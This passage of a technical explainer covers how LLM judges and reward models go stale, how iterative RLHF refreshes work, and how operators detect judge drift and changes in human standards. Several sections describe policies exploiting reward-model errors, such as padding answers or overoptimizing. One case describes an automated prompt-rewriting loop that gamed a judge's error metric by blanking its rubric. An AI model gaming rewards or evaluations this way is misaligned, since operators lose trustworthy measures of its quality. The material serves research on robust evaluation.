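AI judges fine-tuned on examples can become outdated in the same way. Singh, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, tested this by training judges on the responses of older models and using them to evaluate the responses of newer ones. Their main test used difficult math problems with known answers. The weaker, mostly older models solved 17 to 26 percent on a single attempt, and the stronger ones solved 42 to 50 percent.

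Each judge saw a problem and two responses from the same model, one correct and one incorrect, and had to pick the correct one. It saw each pair in both orders and received credit only if it was right both times, so random guessing would score 25 percent. The researchers trained three models as judges, each with three methods. The table shows how the largest judge, Mistral-24B, scored on unseen problems after training with the method that worked best overall.

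| Judge trained on | Score on weak models' responses | Score on strong models' responses |
|---|---|---|
| Weak models' responses | 71.4% | 65.2% |
| Strong models' responses | 68.5% | 71.1% |

The first row shows what Singh and colleagues call future-proofing. The judge trained on weak responses scored 6.2 points lower on strong responses than on weak ones. The second column shows the refresh advantage, where training the judge on data from strong models raised its score on strong responses by 5.9 points. The first column shows backward compatibility, where the newer judge scored 2.9 points lower than the older one on weak responses.

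This judge had the largest future-proofing loss. Across all nine combinations of model and training method, the loss ranged from 0.9 to 6.2 points and averaged 3.6. The refresh advantage ranged from 0.3 to 7.6 points and averaged 4.1. Backward compatibility ranged from a loss of 3.3 points to a gain of 2.1, with an average loss of about 1 point. A developer who retrains a judge on newer responses can therefore usually keep using it for older ones.

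Outdated training doesn't explain the whole future-proofing loss. Even before fine-tuning, the three models scored 2.7 to 4.7 points lower on strong responses, which suggests that these are harder to judge. The refresh advantage is better evidence of staleness because it compares two judges on the same responses. Both effects were smaller on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test covering 14 subjects, where the future-proofing loss was at most 1.8 points and the refresh advantage was between 1.3 and 4.4.

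New questions lowered the judges' scores more than new models did. Singh and colleagues compared judges' scores on new responses to problems from their training data with their scores on responses to unfamiliar problems. Scores were lower on the unfamiliar problems in 17 of 18 comparisons, by up to 10.2 points, and the average drop across all 18 was 4.9 points. In the invented service, a judge could become less accurate when users start asking about new subjects, even if the operator never retrains the policy.

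In these experiments, an answer key determined which response was better. Tone has no answer key, and a judge of tone may become outdated faster or more slowly than a judge of math. The experiments also did not use response models trained to get high scores from these judges. A policy trained that way would favor the responses that the judge overrates, so the loss could be larger.

A changing policy doesn't always make a reward model much less accurate. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) trained a small policy against a judge that estimates the probability that an answer is correct, and used the answer key only to check the judge's estimates. Over 100 training steps and 25,600 answers, the judge's average score stayed 4 to 6 percentage points below the policy's true accuracy, and the gap didn't grow. The answers became longer, but this didn't raise their scores. However, the training may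 have put little pressure on the judge. The policy wrote eight answers to each question, and 57 percent of the time they were all right or all wrong, which left the policy almost nothing to learn from their scores.

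## Retraining on fresh labels and on predicted ones

When a reward model no longer fits what the policy writes, the developer can retrain it with human labels on the policy's current responses. The new labels fill gaps in the old data, but the policy's responses begin to differ from the labeled ones as soon as its training resumes.

### One refresh cycle

Suppose the invented service refreshes its reward model every quarter, with 13,000 new comparisons each time. A cycle has five steps:

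1. The operator draws prompts from recent traffic, and the current policy writes two responses to each.
2. People choose the better response in each pair.
3. The operator adds these comparisons to the earlier ones. By the fourth quarter it has 52,000, of which a quarter are new.
4. It trains a new reward model on the combined set.
5. It trains the policy against the new reward model. The resulting policy writes the responses that people will compare next quarter.

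Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) ran an early version of this cycle at Anthropic, described in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Their reward models were least reliable at high scores, and they suspected that the training data contained too few responses good enough to earn them. A trained policy writes more such responses, so they had crowd workers compare its responses, mixed the results with the existing data, and trained a new reward model and a new policy. Training also makes a policy's responses less varied, so they collected comparisons from several versions of the policy at once. Xiong, Dong and colleagues (2023) report in *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* that this project and Meta's Llama 2 typically repeated the cycle every week. Meta started with 1.5 million open-source comparisons and kept them in the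 training data throughout.

Crowd workers preferred Anthropic's refreshed model to one trained without refreshes, but the refreshed model had also been trained on about 20 percent more data and with better settings. Bai and colleagues therefore trained two more policies with identical settings and about 44,000 comparisons each. The first learned only from comparisons of responses from the project's early models. The second learned from an equal mix of those comparisons, comparisons of responses that a reward model had picked as the best of several, and comparisons of responses from refreshed policies. Crowd workers clearly preferred the second policy, so the improvement came from which responses people had labeled.

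Later refreshes may bring smaller gains because good responses are harder to tell apart. The final reward model correctly predicted crowd workers' choices 74 percent of the time for the early responses, 70 percent for the best-of-several responses and 67 percent for those from refreshed policies.

Collecting fresh labels also doesn't solve the problem if workers are asked the wrong question. Bai and colleagues asked crowd workers to pick the more harmful of two responses to find the models' weaknesses. The models learned from those labels what to avoid, but very little about how to answer a harmful request well. Many of them recommended therapy or professional help whenever a user expressed any displeasure. Using more helpfulness prompts in training partly solved this. The researchers hoped to have crowd workers choose the best response instead in later rounds.

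### What to keep from earlier rounds

A developer who repeats the cycle must decide what to do with the old labels, the old reward models and the old policy. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) compared the options over four rounds. The policy had 410 million parameters, and the reward models had 70 million, or 160 million in some tests. As in the experiments by Gao and colleagues, a larger reward model replaced human judges. This one had 7 billion parameters. In each round the policy generated two responses to each of 1,000 instructions, and the larger model chose between them. The researchers ran nearly every combination with eight random seeds.

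| Decision in each round | Options | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Which comparisons to train on | The newest 1,000, a sample of 1,000 from all rounds, or all of them pooled | Pooling worked best, and sampling was slightly better than using the newest |
| Which reward model to use | The newest, the average or lowest score from all of them, or one model with averaged parameters | Little difference at 70 million parameters. At 160 million, the average and lowest scores came close to pooling the data |
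| Where the policy starts | The original fine-tuned model, the latest policy, or a blend | The original model was most reliable and the latest policy did worst |

After one round, the policy's true score fell below zero once its KL divergence from the starting model passed about 200. After four rounds, policies that started from the original model still had positive scores at such distances. This held even when the reward model had learned from only the newest 1,000 comparisons, as many as in the first round, so fresh labels helped even when there were no more of them.

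Pooling gave the fourth reward model 4,000 comparisons and improved the results further, especially at KL divergences between 50 and 200. Training on 1,000 comparisons sampled from all rounds was only slightly better than training on the newest 1,000. Most of the benefit of pooling therefore seems to come from having more labels rather than from mixing old and new ones.

Continuing from the latest policy was risky because it carried earlier mistakes forward. Policies trained this way overoptimized again in the second round, and their average true score did not rise above zero in the third or fourth. Long training had also made their responses less varied, so later rounds had a narrower range of responses to learn from. Starting from a blend of earlier policies led to steady improvement, but runs that had overoptimized badly did not recover. For the invented service, these results suggest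 keeping all the old labels but restarting each quarter's policy training from the original fine-tuned model.

For most methods, the gains shrank after three rounds, and some overoptimization remained after four rounds under every design. The remaining errors could be larger with human labelers, who can get tired, misread instructions, or change their standards, unlike the larger reward model that supplied the labels here.

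### When the policy produces its own reward model's data

Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026), in *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF*, offer an explanation for why errors can survive repeated retraining of the reward model. People label whatever the policy writes, so the policy's behavior determines what the next reward model can learn. Each change to the policy therefore affects both its current scores and its scores after the next retraining, but standard training accounts for only the current scores.

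Suppose the reward model overrates padded answers. The policy starts padding, people mark those answers down, and the next reward model corrects the mistake. But by then the policy is producing kinds of answers that people had rarely labeled before. The reward model is likely to have other errors on these answers, and the policy learns to exploit those next. Gauthier and colleagues call it alignment collapse when this loop keeps the policy from reaching what people want and retraining reinforces the errors.

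They work out what a policy would maximize if its training took the later scores into account:

effective reward = r(x, y) + g · I(x, y)

Here r(x, y) is the current score of response y to prompt x, I(x, y) is the shift in the reward model's parameters if this response counted slightly more in its training, and g is the direction of parameter change that would raise the policy's average score fastest. The product of I(x, y) and g is positive if learning from this response would raise the policy's later scores, and negative if it would lower them. The effective reward is therefore the current score plus the response's effect on scores after retraining. For a response that the reward model overrates, the second term is usually negative, because a correct label exposes the error.

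The full second term is too expensive to calculate for a large model. A simplified version considers only how a response would change its own score:

correction = −(r − U) × s²

U is the response's true quality, and s measures how strongly its score reacts to small changes in the reward model's parameters. The policy then maximizes the score plus γ times the correction. The earlier example about answer length shows the effect. Its reward model was a straight line with two parameters, so s² is 1 + x², where x is the length in hundreds of words. The table uses γ = 0.05.

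| Length in words | True quality | Score | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| 400 | 1.6 | 2.2 | 1.7 |
| 600 | 1.2 | 3.2 | −0.5 |
| 800 | 0.0 | 4.2 | −9.5 |

The 400-word answer, which is really the best, now has the highest score. But the operator would need to know U, the true quality of every response, and would then hardly need a reward model. Gauthier and colleagues therefore propose a "lookahead" version that needs no extra labels and estimates the error from the last two reward models. If retraining has just lowered the score of a response, the reward model had probably overrated it.

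Both versions depend on labels that are right on average. If padding also impresses the labelers, retraining raises the scores of padded answers, and the second term of the effective reward becomes a bonus for padding.

In a simulation, the policy chose points in a ten-dimensional space where the true quality of each point was known, and the reward model received five new, exactly correct labels in each of 4,000 rounds. Under standard training, the policy approached the best point and then drifted away, so accurate and current labels were not enough to keep it there. The reward model was too small to represent the true quality well, and it trained only on the latest 50 labels. Making it much larger mostly eliminated this collapse. So did training it on every label collected so far, which fits the advantage Wolf and colleagues found for pooling. Training on the latest 500 labels did not reliably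 help.

The researchers also tried both penalties on a language model, Llama-3.2-1B. It wrote eight short responses to each of 500 prompts and was trained on the highest-scoring response to each. A frozen copy of the model supplied the preference labels, based on how predictable the wording was under that copy. Another model, Qwen3.5-9B, then compared the trained versions' answers to the 817 questions in TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods.

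| Penalty, compared with standard training | Wins | Losses | Ties | Share of decided comparisons won |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uses the labeler's preferences | 440 | 256 | 121 | 63.2% |
| Lookahead | 242 | 201 | 374 | 54.6% |

To calculate the more successful penalty, the system consulted the labeler about all eight candidates before choosing one. Standard training used a label only for the response already chosen, so part of the gain may come from extra labels. The lookahead comparison is fairer but less certain. It used one training run per method, and if the two methods were equally good, a lead at least that large would occur about 3 percent of the time. It is also unclear how far the result applies to human labels, because the labeler rewarded predictable wording while the final judge assessed truthfulness.

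### What a predicted label can add

A developer could avoid paying for fresh labels by having a model judge the policy's new responses. Whether this helps depends on whether the labeling model has information that the reward model lacks.

Under the Bradley–Terry formula, each comparison changes the reward model in proportion to

predicted probability that A wins − labeled probability that A wins

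Suppose the reward model predicts that 73 percent of people will choose A over B, but only 40 percent do. Training on their choices lowers A's score relative to B's, because the prediction exceeds the actual share by 0.33. If the label is the reward model's own prediction, the difference is 0.73 − 0.73 = 0 and the scores don't change. If the developer records that prediction as a definite win for A, the difference is 0.73 − 1 = −0.27, and A's relative score rises whether or not people prefer A. A separate judge can correct the reward model, but only on comparisons where the judge is right and the reward model is wrong.

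In self-rewarding training, which Weizhe Yuan and colleagues introduced in 2024, the policy is its own judge. It writes responses, evaluates them and trains on the evaluations, and the updated model does both jobs in the next round. *Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026) analyzes a simple form of this, where the reward for a response is the logarithm of the probability that the model itself gives it:

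reward(y) = log P(y)

Training on this reward makes likely responses even more likely. Suppose a question has two possible answers, to which the model gives probabilities of 60 and 40 percent, and a KL penalty with a weight of 1 keeps each round's model close to the previous round's. Each round then squares the odds, so the probability of the more likely answer rises from 60 percent to 69, 84 and 96 percent over three rounds.

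If that answer is right, the model has become much more reliable without any new labels. The outside information came from its earlier training, which had already made the right answer the more likely one. But if the right answer starts at 40 percent, its probability falls to 4 percent. The method can make a model more consistent where it already tends to be right, but it can't reveal that people want something the model rates as unlikely.

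Later versions try to make the signal more informative. *Temporal Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) uses past and future versions of the model to keep the chosen and rejected responses distinct, because responses from the same version could become too similar for the comparison to teach the model much. *Positive-Unlabeled Reinforcement Learning Distillation for On-Premise Small Models* (2026) describes purely self-generated signals as often unstable and prone to drift. Its method therefore adds one answer from a teacher model, which the small model uses as an example of a good response when judging its own candidates as a group.

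The large systems that judge their own outputs also use outside information. DeepSeek gave its model rubrics and a small set of human annotations, and Moonshot first trained its critic on existing preference data. Bai and colleagues replaced human-written prompts with 369,000 written by a language model, which worked from about ten good human-written examples at a time. Policies learned about as efficiently from these prompts as from the crowd workers' prompts. The reward model that scored the answers was still trained on people's choices.

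Outside information doesn't help if the system uses it badly. Wahi (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, describes a loop in which one language model repeatedly rewrote an AI judge's instructions to bring its code-quality ratings closer to a set of reference ratings. One rewrite replaced the whole rubric with a placeholder. The judge stopped producing ratings, and the software filled each gap with a 3 out of 5. A constant 3 was closer to the references than the judge's real ratings, so the average error fell from 0.96 to 0.92 and the system kept the rewrite.

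Senior engineers rated only 15 of the 54 codebases in the final version of that benchmark. A model tuned to within 0.3 points of their ratings, on average, rated the other 39. This made the benchmark affordable, but a judge's agreement with the ratings of those 39 shows only that it resembles the tuned model. Wahi recommends mechanical checks that an AI judge can't overrule, such as rejecting any rewrite that breaks the output format.

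### Judges that favor related models

If a developer uses the same AI model to train a policy and to evaluate it, the policy can score well by picking up that model's habits. In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) measured how large this effect can be. They had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answer 30,000 prompts, and trained smaller "student" models on each set of answers. The three large models then judged the students against one another.

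To measure the bias, the researchers took two judges and a student of each. Suppose GPT-4o's student wins 60 percent of comparisons when GPT-4o is the judge and 40 percent when Gemini is. The average is 50 percent, so GPT-4o's figure is 20 percent above it. The preference leakage score is this excess averaged over the two students.

| Pair of judges | Mistral 7B students | Qwen 2.5 14B students |
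|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Gemini | 23.6% | 27.9% |
| Llama and Gemini | 16.4% | 21.9% |
| GPT-4o and Llama | −0.1% | 1.7% |

The scores in the last row are near zero, so using the same model as teacher and judge does not always produce a measurable bias. Li and colleagues then varied how the judge was related to the training data, using the Mistral students of GPT-4o and Gemini.

| How the judge was related to the training data | Leakage score |
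|---|---|
| The judge wrote the answers | 23.6% |
| A student of the judge wrote the answers | 19.3% to 22.3% |
| A model from the same series as the judge wrote the answers | 8.9% |
| A model from the same family but a different series wrote the answers | 2.8% |
| The judge only chose between pairs of the student's answers | 5.2% |

The setup in the last row is the closest to replacing human labels with predicted ones. Its score is much lower than when the student copied the judge's answers, but this was only one round of training. Repeated refreshes would expose the policy to the same preferences each time.

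Much of the leakage comes from style. When another model rewrote the responses to remove distinctive style, the score for GPT-4o and Gemini fell from 17.5 to 9.0 percent. The judges favored their students' responses even though they could not reliably recognize them when asked. A small classifier, however, could tell which of three students had written a response 82 percent of the time.

The leakage score compares AI judges only with each other, so it can't show which one agrees more with people. To find out, Li and colleagues collected human-labeled comparisons that involved models trained on GPT-4's output. They calculated how often GPT-4 chose the related model when people had preferred the other, and subtracted the rate of the opposite mistake. The difference was 17.8 percentage points. Changing the judge's instructions did not reduce it, and having the judge reason step by step reduced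 it only to 15.6. Adjusting the scores with a held-out set reduced it to 7.3.

### AI relevance judgments in search

Search engineers face the same choice between human and predicted judgments. At the Text REtrieval Conference (TREC), which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) organizes, teams run their search systems on a common set of questions, and human assessors judge how relevant the results are. An AI judge can assess far more results than people can. The organizers can check its judgments by ranking the systems once by the AI's judgments and once by the assessors', then comparing the two rankings.

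An AI judge's ranking of many systems can correlate closely with a human ranking even if the judge badly overrates the few systems related to it. Arena-Hard, one of the two chatbot benchmarks in the leakage study, has a rank correlation of 0.967 with human voters. But the leakage score for GPT-4o and Gemini on this benchmark was 28.7 percent with the Mistral students and 37.1 percent with the Qwen students.

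Dietz (2026), in *Human-in-the-Loop Nugget Annotation for Accountable LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, argues that evaluation becomes circular when systems produce results with the same approach the judge uses to grade them. Dietz compares this to a fifth-grader grading their own essays, and says a better language model would not solve the circularity.

An invented example shows how a team could benefit. Suppose a search finds 100 documents, and people consider 20 of them relevant. The AI judge approves 18 of those 20 and wrongly approves 8 of the other 80. One team runs the same judge on all 100 documents and returns ten of the 26 the judge approved. Another team uses a different method and returns nine relevant documents and one irrelevant one.

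| System | Relevant according to the AI judge | Relevant according to people |
|---|---|---|
| Selects documents with the judge | 100% | About 69% |
| Uses a different method | About 82% | 90% |

The AI judge ranks the worse system first. The organizers might have found that the judge agreed well with people before any team used it inside its system, so they would need new human judgments of the tuned system's results to notice the problem.

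Dietz's alternative divides the work between people and AI. It builds on nugget-based evaluation, which began at TREC about two decades ago. A nugget is a single piece of information that a good answer should contain. In early evaluations, NIST assessors checked by hand which nuggets each answer contained, which made the method expensive. In Dietz's prototype, experts highlight important passages or write notes about what matters. A language model can turn a note into a clear question, but it can't propose new criteria. The experts mark each nugget as something an answer must have, should have or should avoid, and the model searches every system's answers for it.

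Once the experts have written the nuggets for a question, the model can apply them to any number of systems. Like the rubrics developers use in training, the nuggets may miss a strength or fault that nobody anticipated. A team could also tune its answers to the matching model by adding wording that counts as a match without giving the information. Because the model records the evidence for each match, an assessor can check the passage to see whether the answer deserved credit. Dietz describes how the prototype works but does not test how well it resists such tuning.

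## Telling a changed model from a changed judge or a changed human standard

An operator who keeps retraining the policy and updating the judge will eventually see a quality score fall. The policy's responses may have become worse. The judge may now score the same responses differently, which is judge drift. Or people may expect more from a response than they did when they labeled earlier ones, which is standard drift.

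The operator of the invented service can take four measurements. The table shows how each one changes under each cause.

| Measurement | Responses became worse | Judge became stricter | People became stricter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge's average on new responses | Falls | Falls | Unchanged |
| People's average on new responses | Falls | Unchanged | Falls |
| Judge's average on stored responses | Unchanged | Falls | Unchanged |
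| People's average on stored responses | Unchanged | Unchanged | Falls |

If ratings fall, the operator can have the judge and people each rate stored responses again. Lower ratings than before on the same responses suggest that whoever gave them has become stricter, while unchanged ratings suggest that the new responses are worse. The operator can also tell a stricter judge from stricter people by checking whose average rating fell on the new responses.

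Standard drift doesn't change the judge's scores, because the judge still applies the standard in its original labels or rubric. An operator who tracks only those scores won't notice the drift. It shows up in the random audit and in any estimate that uses the audit to correct the judge's average. But a drop in either could also mean that the policy now makes mistakes the judge misses, so the operator still needs people to re-label some stored responses to tell which happened.

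### How much a new judge version changes the scores

Many operators use a judge that another company hosts and updates. *LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026) used 12 language models to score 2,377 student essays and compared five older versions with their replacements. All five replacements changed the average score on the Portuguese essays, by up to 133 points on a scale of 0 to 1,000. A school that switched judges after grading one class could have recorded an average 133 points lower for the next class, even if both classes wrote equally well.

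Checking a judge's correlation with human scores can miss such a shift, because adding the same number to every score leaves the correlation unchanged. The 12 judges' scores all correlated with human scores at between 0.47 and 0.56, yet their average scores for the same essays differed by as much as 219 points.

Re-scoring 20 stored essays was enough to detect four of the five version changes, and detecting the smallest change would have taken about 100. An operator should also keep the old judge's scores, since the old version may become unavailable. During the study, the provider cut off access to one of the 12 models after it had scored the Portuguese essays but before it scored the English ones.

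A newer or larger model isn't reliably a better judge. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) compared judges of increasing size from the Qwen3 family and successive releases of MiniMax models. The only robust improvement was from the smallest Qwen3 model to the next size up.

### An alarm that assigns the cause

Li (2026), in *Who Drifted*, describes a monitor that watches for falling quality and judge drift at the same time. It uses a cheap judge for every response and a more expensive one, the strong judge, for a sample. In the main configuration, it works as follows:

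1. Before monitoring starts, the operator sets aside an anchor set of 200 items with human labels. The strong judge scores them all, and the average gap between its scores and the labels becomes the baseline.
2. While the service runs, the strong judge scores a random 30 percent of responses. A quality alarm goes off if scores on any topic and criterion have fallen too far.
3. After every fifth response, the strong judge re-scores one anchor, drawn at random. A judge alarm goes off if the gap has moved away from the baseline.
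4. A rule compares the times of the two alarms and blames the product, the judge or neither.

Worse responses can't set off the judge alarm except by coincidence, because the anchors and their labels never change. A stricter judge can set off both alarms, because it also lowers the scores of new responses. The rule therefore attributes the change to the judge if the judge alarm goes off first, or if it goes off within a set number of responses (the guard window) after the quality alarm. If the quality alarm goes off and the guard window passes without a judge alarm, the rule attributes the change to the product.

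The judge alarm has to remain reliable even if the operator checks it after every re-score. Li achieves this by treating the evidence as a gambler's money. Scores run from 0 to 1, and the gap for one anchor is

gap = (judge's score − human label + 1) / 2

The evidence starts at 1, and each re-score multiplies it by

1 + λ × (baseline gap − new gap)

where λ is the size of the bet, which the monitor chooses from earlier re-scores only. If the judge hasn't changed, this multiplier averages exactly 1, so the gambler is playing a fair game. In a fair game, the chance of ever multiplying the starting money by 100 is at most 1 in 100, however long the game lasts. If the judge has become stricter, the new gaps tend to be smaller than the baseline and the money grows. A second bet with the opposite sign grows if the judge has become more lenient.

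Suppose the baseline gap is 0.50, every re-score now gives 0.45, and λ is 1. Each re-score multiplies the evidence by 1.05, so the evidence passes 100 after 95 re-scores, or 475 responses. Real gaps vary from item to item, which slows the growth. On a dataset with five criteria, Li runs ten of these bets and sets the threshold at 100 for each, so the chance of even one false alarm about the judge is at most 10 percent over the monitor's whole life.

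The usual method is much less reliable. After every new score, it compares a recent average with the baseline and raises an alarm if chance would produce such a difference less than 5 percent of the time. When nothing changed, this rolling test raised a false alarm in 75 percent of streams of 1,200 responses, compared with 3 percent for Li's method. The 5 percent risk applies to a single test, so the overall risk grows with repeated testing. With 27 independent tests, the risk of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95^27, or 75 percent. Li's streams allowed about 240 tests, but these overlapped and so were not independent.

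### Can the rule tell the two apart?

Li tested the monitor on NVIDIA's HelpSteer2 dataset and on a set of rated summaries. In the first test, Li silently replaced the strong judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, with Gemini 3.5 Flash, which gave slightly higher scores on most criteria. The monitor detected the replacement in 60 of 60 runs on HelpSteer2 and 50 of 60 on the summaries. With only 50 anchors, re-scored after every twentieth response, it detected the replacement in 4 of 60 runs on each dataset.

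This test shows that the monitor can detect a subtle change, but provides little evidence that it can identify the cause. The quality alarm responds only to falling scores, so a more lenient judge can't set it off. A harder test used the same Gemini model with a stricter prompt that told it to choose the lower score when in doubt. In half of the 120 runs on each dataset, the quality of the responses also fell. The table shows how often the rule attributed the change to the judge.

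| Guard window | HelpSteer2 | Summaries |
|---|---|---|
| 50 responses | 91 of 120 | 115 of 120 |
| 150 responses | 102 of 120 | 119 of 120 |
| 300 responses | 110 of 120 | 120 of 120 |

In the remaining runs, the rule wrongly identified the product as the cause. The stricter prompt lowered the scores of summaries more, so the judge alarm went off sooner. With a wider window, the operator waits longer before blaming the product, but the rule did not miss more real declines.

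The results count "judge" as the right answer even in runs where quality had also fallen, so after that answer the operator has to set a new baseline and check the responses again. When only the responses became worse, the rule attributed the decline to the product in 41 of 60 runs on HelpSteer2 and 56 of 60 on the summaries. It missed the decline in most of the other runs and attributed it to the judge in two runs on each dataset.

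The judge alarm also has to be fast compared with the quality alarm. Li tested this by making the judge artificially stricter, using 50 anchors and re-scoring one after every 20 responses. The quality alarm usually went off long before the judge alarm, and the rule wrongly attributed the change to the product in 98 of 120 runs on HelpSteer2. The main configuration cost about 64 percent as much as having the strong judge score every response, and the anchors accounted for less than a third of that cost.

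In Li's tests, the judge alarm typically needed 40 to 110 re-scores. If the invented service re-scored one anchor for every 1,000 responses, it would reach 100 re-scores in less than a day. A change that affects only one topic would take longer to detect, because the judge alarm combines anchors from all topics.

### Shifted scale, changed order and lost resolution

Once an operator knows the judge has changed, the next step depends on how it changed. Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, studied three judge upgrades using 348 research proposals based on submissions to machine-learning conferences. The proposals stayed the same, so only the judge could change the scores.

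A judge can fail in three ways. Its scale can shift, so that it scores everything higher or lower but ranks items as before. Its order can change, so that some items overtake others. Or it can stop distinguishing between items. In the table, a change of 1 standard deviation (SD) equals the typical spread of scores between proposals. The last column shows how much more the top 30 percent of proposals changed between versions than when one version scored them twice.

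| Upgrade | Average change on ordinary proposals | Main failure | Extra turnover in the top 30 percent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 to 3.6 | 0.33 SD more lenient | Shifted scale | 12 points |
| Gemma 3 to 4 | 0.11 SD stricter, possibly zero | Changed order | 35 points |
| Mistral Small 3.1 to 3.2 | 0.45 SD more lenient | Lost resolution | 14 points |

Gemma's average score hardly changed, but the new version was 0.80 SD stricter on the third of proposals that human reviewers had rated lowest and 0.43 SD more lenient on the third they had rated highest. No single correction to the scores can undo both changes. The new version also agreed better with the reviewers than any of the other five judges did, so a judge can improve and still produce scores that can't be compared with its old ones.

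The new Mistral judge gave 93 percent of the proposals the same score. A team that looked only at the average score would have concluded that the judge was a little more lenient. It still wrote a different, specific explanation for each proposal, and the number of defects it listed still separated sound proposals from flawed ones. Rewording the prompt without changing its meaning restored part of the variation in scores. The judge could still tell good code from bad in a separate test, so an operator can't infer from one task how a judge will do on another.

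### The 200-call audit

Zhang and Yang propose an audit that an operator can run before switching to a new judge. It uses 48 anchors, of which 12 are sound proposals, 12 are flawed and 24 are ordinary ones. Scoring each anchor twice with both versions takes 192 calls. The operator then asks three questions in order:

| Question | Warning sign | Action |
|---|---|---|
| Has the judge lost resolution? | More than half the items get the same score, or sound and flawed items differ by less than 0.30 SD | Don't use the new judge |
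| Has the order changed? | The two versions' rankings agree less than either version's rankings agree when it scores the items twice | Re-score old items, or keep the old judge |
| Has the scale shifted? | The versions disagree about accepting or rejecting more than 10 percent of items | Adjust the scores using the anchors |

Zhang and Yang set these thresholds after seeing much of their data. They then tested the first and last questions on two new pairs of judges. For the upgrade from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5, the audit recommended adjusting the scores. The adjustment reduced disagreement over whether to accept ordinary proposals from 33 to 19 percent.

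The question about order looks too sensitive as written. On the anchors, the agreement score between the GPT versions' rankings was 0.85 out of 1, while the versions' scores against themselves were 0.89 and 0.92. This difference would count as a changed order, although Zhang and Yang describe the ranking as intact. All three open-weight upgrades, including Qwen's, would also count as changing the order. An operator might do better to decide in advance how much disagreement matters.

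Anchors can also be misleading about the size of a shift. The Gemma upgrade looked 0.30 SD stricter on the anchors, nearly three times the shift on ordinary proposals. The mix of items probably explains part of this, because the new version was stricter mainly on weak proposals and a quarter of the anchors were deliberately flawed. The average shift is about 0.06 SD when weak, middle and strong proposals are equally common, but rises to 0.24 SD when half are weak and the rest are split evenly between middle and strong.

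Anchors can also understate a shift. GPT-5.5 was 0.45 SD stricter than the model it replaced on the anchors, but 0.73 SD stricter on ordinary proposals. An operator who needs the size of the shift can have both versions score a random sample of recent responses, which requires no new human labels.

### What a frozen anchor set can't reveal

Suppose people labeled the invented service's anchors in January. By June, users have become impatient with long disclaimers, and reviewers reject responses they would have accepted in January. The judge still accepts those responses. When it re-scores the anchors, it agrees with the January labels as closely as before, so the monitor reports no change.

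If the operator then updates the judge to reject long disclaimers, its scores move away from January's labels and the judge alarm goes off, even though the judge now matches people better. Li therefore recommends having people re-label the anchors periodically to set a new baseline.

Anchors also miss errors that appear only in new kinds of output. If a retrained policy starts to invent convincing legal citations and no anchor contains one, re-scoring the anchors can't show that the judge accepts them. Re-labeling the anchors wouldn't help either, because people have to see the new responses to catch the problem.

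Netflix collects such labels continuously. Kong, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *The Lifecycle of LLM-as-a-Judge for Large-Scale Recommendation Explanations*, describe a judge that checks short messages about why a viewer might like a title. It evaluated hundreds of thousands of messages a week during online tests, while people rated about 300 new ones. If the judge's agreement with people falls too far, the system starts revising the judge's rubric, and a person reviews the revision. The new ratings also join the benchmark, which began with about 900 examples.

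With 300 labels and 90 percent agreement, the margin of error is about 3.4 points, so a small decline could take several weeks to confirm. The decline could come from a change in the judge, the messages or the raters' standards. Having the judge re-score old messages and the raters re-label them would help to tell which.

### Measuring a change in people's standards

In *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation*, Zhang, Wang and Chen (2025) asked 63 researchers to rate six AI-generated research ideas and one idea from a published paper in each of two rounds, typically about three weeks apart. Between rounds, the experimenters adjusted their AI evaluator to match the first ratings and used it to choose the AI ideas for the second round. Participants rated the same published idea both times and didn't know beforehand that they would see it again.

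The AI ideas scored 0.29 points higher in the second round, on a scale of 0 to 10, but the unchanged idea gained 0.44 points. After the experimenters subtracted each person's change on the unchanged idea, the AI ideas scored 0.16 points lower than before.

The experiment is better evidence for the method than for a change in standards. The rise of 0.44 could be chance, since its 95 percent confidence interval runs from −0.12 to 1.01. The interval for the corrected result runs from −0.77 to 0.45, which includes 0.29, so the AI ideas may really have improved by 0.29 points. One person's ratings of the same idea also varied so much that only a change of more than about 4.4 points would be convincing. Detecting a small change in standards therefore takes many repeated items, many people or both.

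Suppose the invented service mixes 500 stored responses into its reviewers' normal work, without showing the earlier labels. The reviewers change 7 percent of the responses from accept to reject and 3 percent from reject to accept. Acceptance has fallen by 4 points, with a standard error of about 1.4 points, so chance is an unlikely explanation. The operator should use the same reviewers in both rounds where possible, because a difference between two groups of people could look like a change over time.

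### Standards that change while people grade

Human standards can change within a single session. In *Who Validates the Validators?* (2024), Shreya Shankar and colleagues watched people grade a model's outputs in order to build automatic checks. The participants needed criteria to grade the outputs, but had to grade outputs to find out what their criteria were. They added criteria when they saw new types of bad output, and they also reinterpreted existing ones. Shankar and colleagues called this criteria drift.

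Graders who try to stay consistent can hide a change in their own standards. One participant gave an output a bad grade to match earlier grades, without believing the output was bad. Such a label makes the dataset look more reliable but describes the person's current view less accurately.

*Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* (2024) reports a similar pattern. After seeing outputs, participants were more inclined to add criteria about formatting and readability. The study raises the question of whether their standards had changed or they were reacting to those particular outputs. An operator would want to update the judge if standards had changed, but a criterion prompted by particular outputs might be irrelevant to next month's responses. Asking the same people to grade a different set of outputs later would help distinguish the two.

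### Moving the judge to a new standard

When people's standards have changed, the simplest way to update the judge is to rewrite its rubric. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) tested whether a judge follows such a change. The researchers took 1,000 health conversations from HealthBench and reversed the meaning of the rubric criteria. A judge that followed the rubric should have reversed its verdict every time. The judge did so for 16.8 percent of responses from one model and 32.2 percent of those from another. A language model wrote the reversed criteria, and some may have been imperfect, although the researchers checked them by hand. Even so, an operator should test a revised rubric on newly labeled responses before relying on it.

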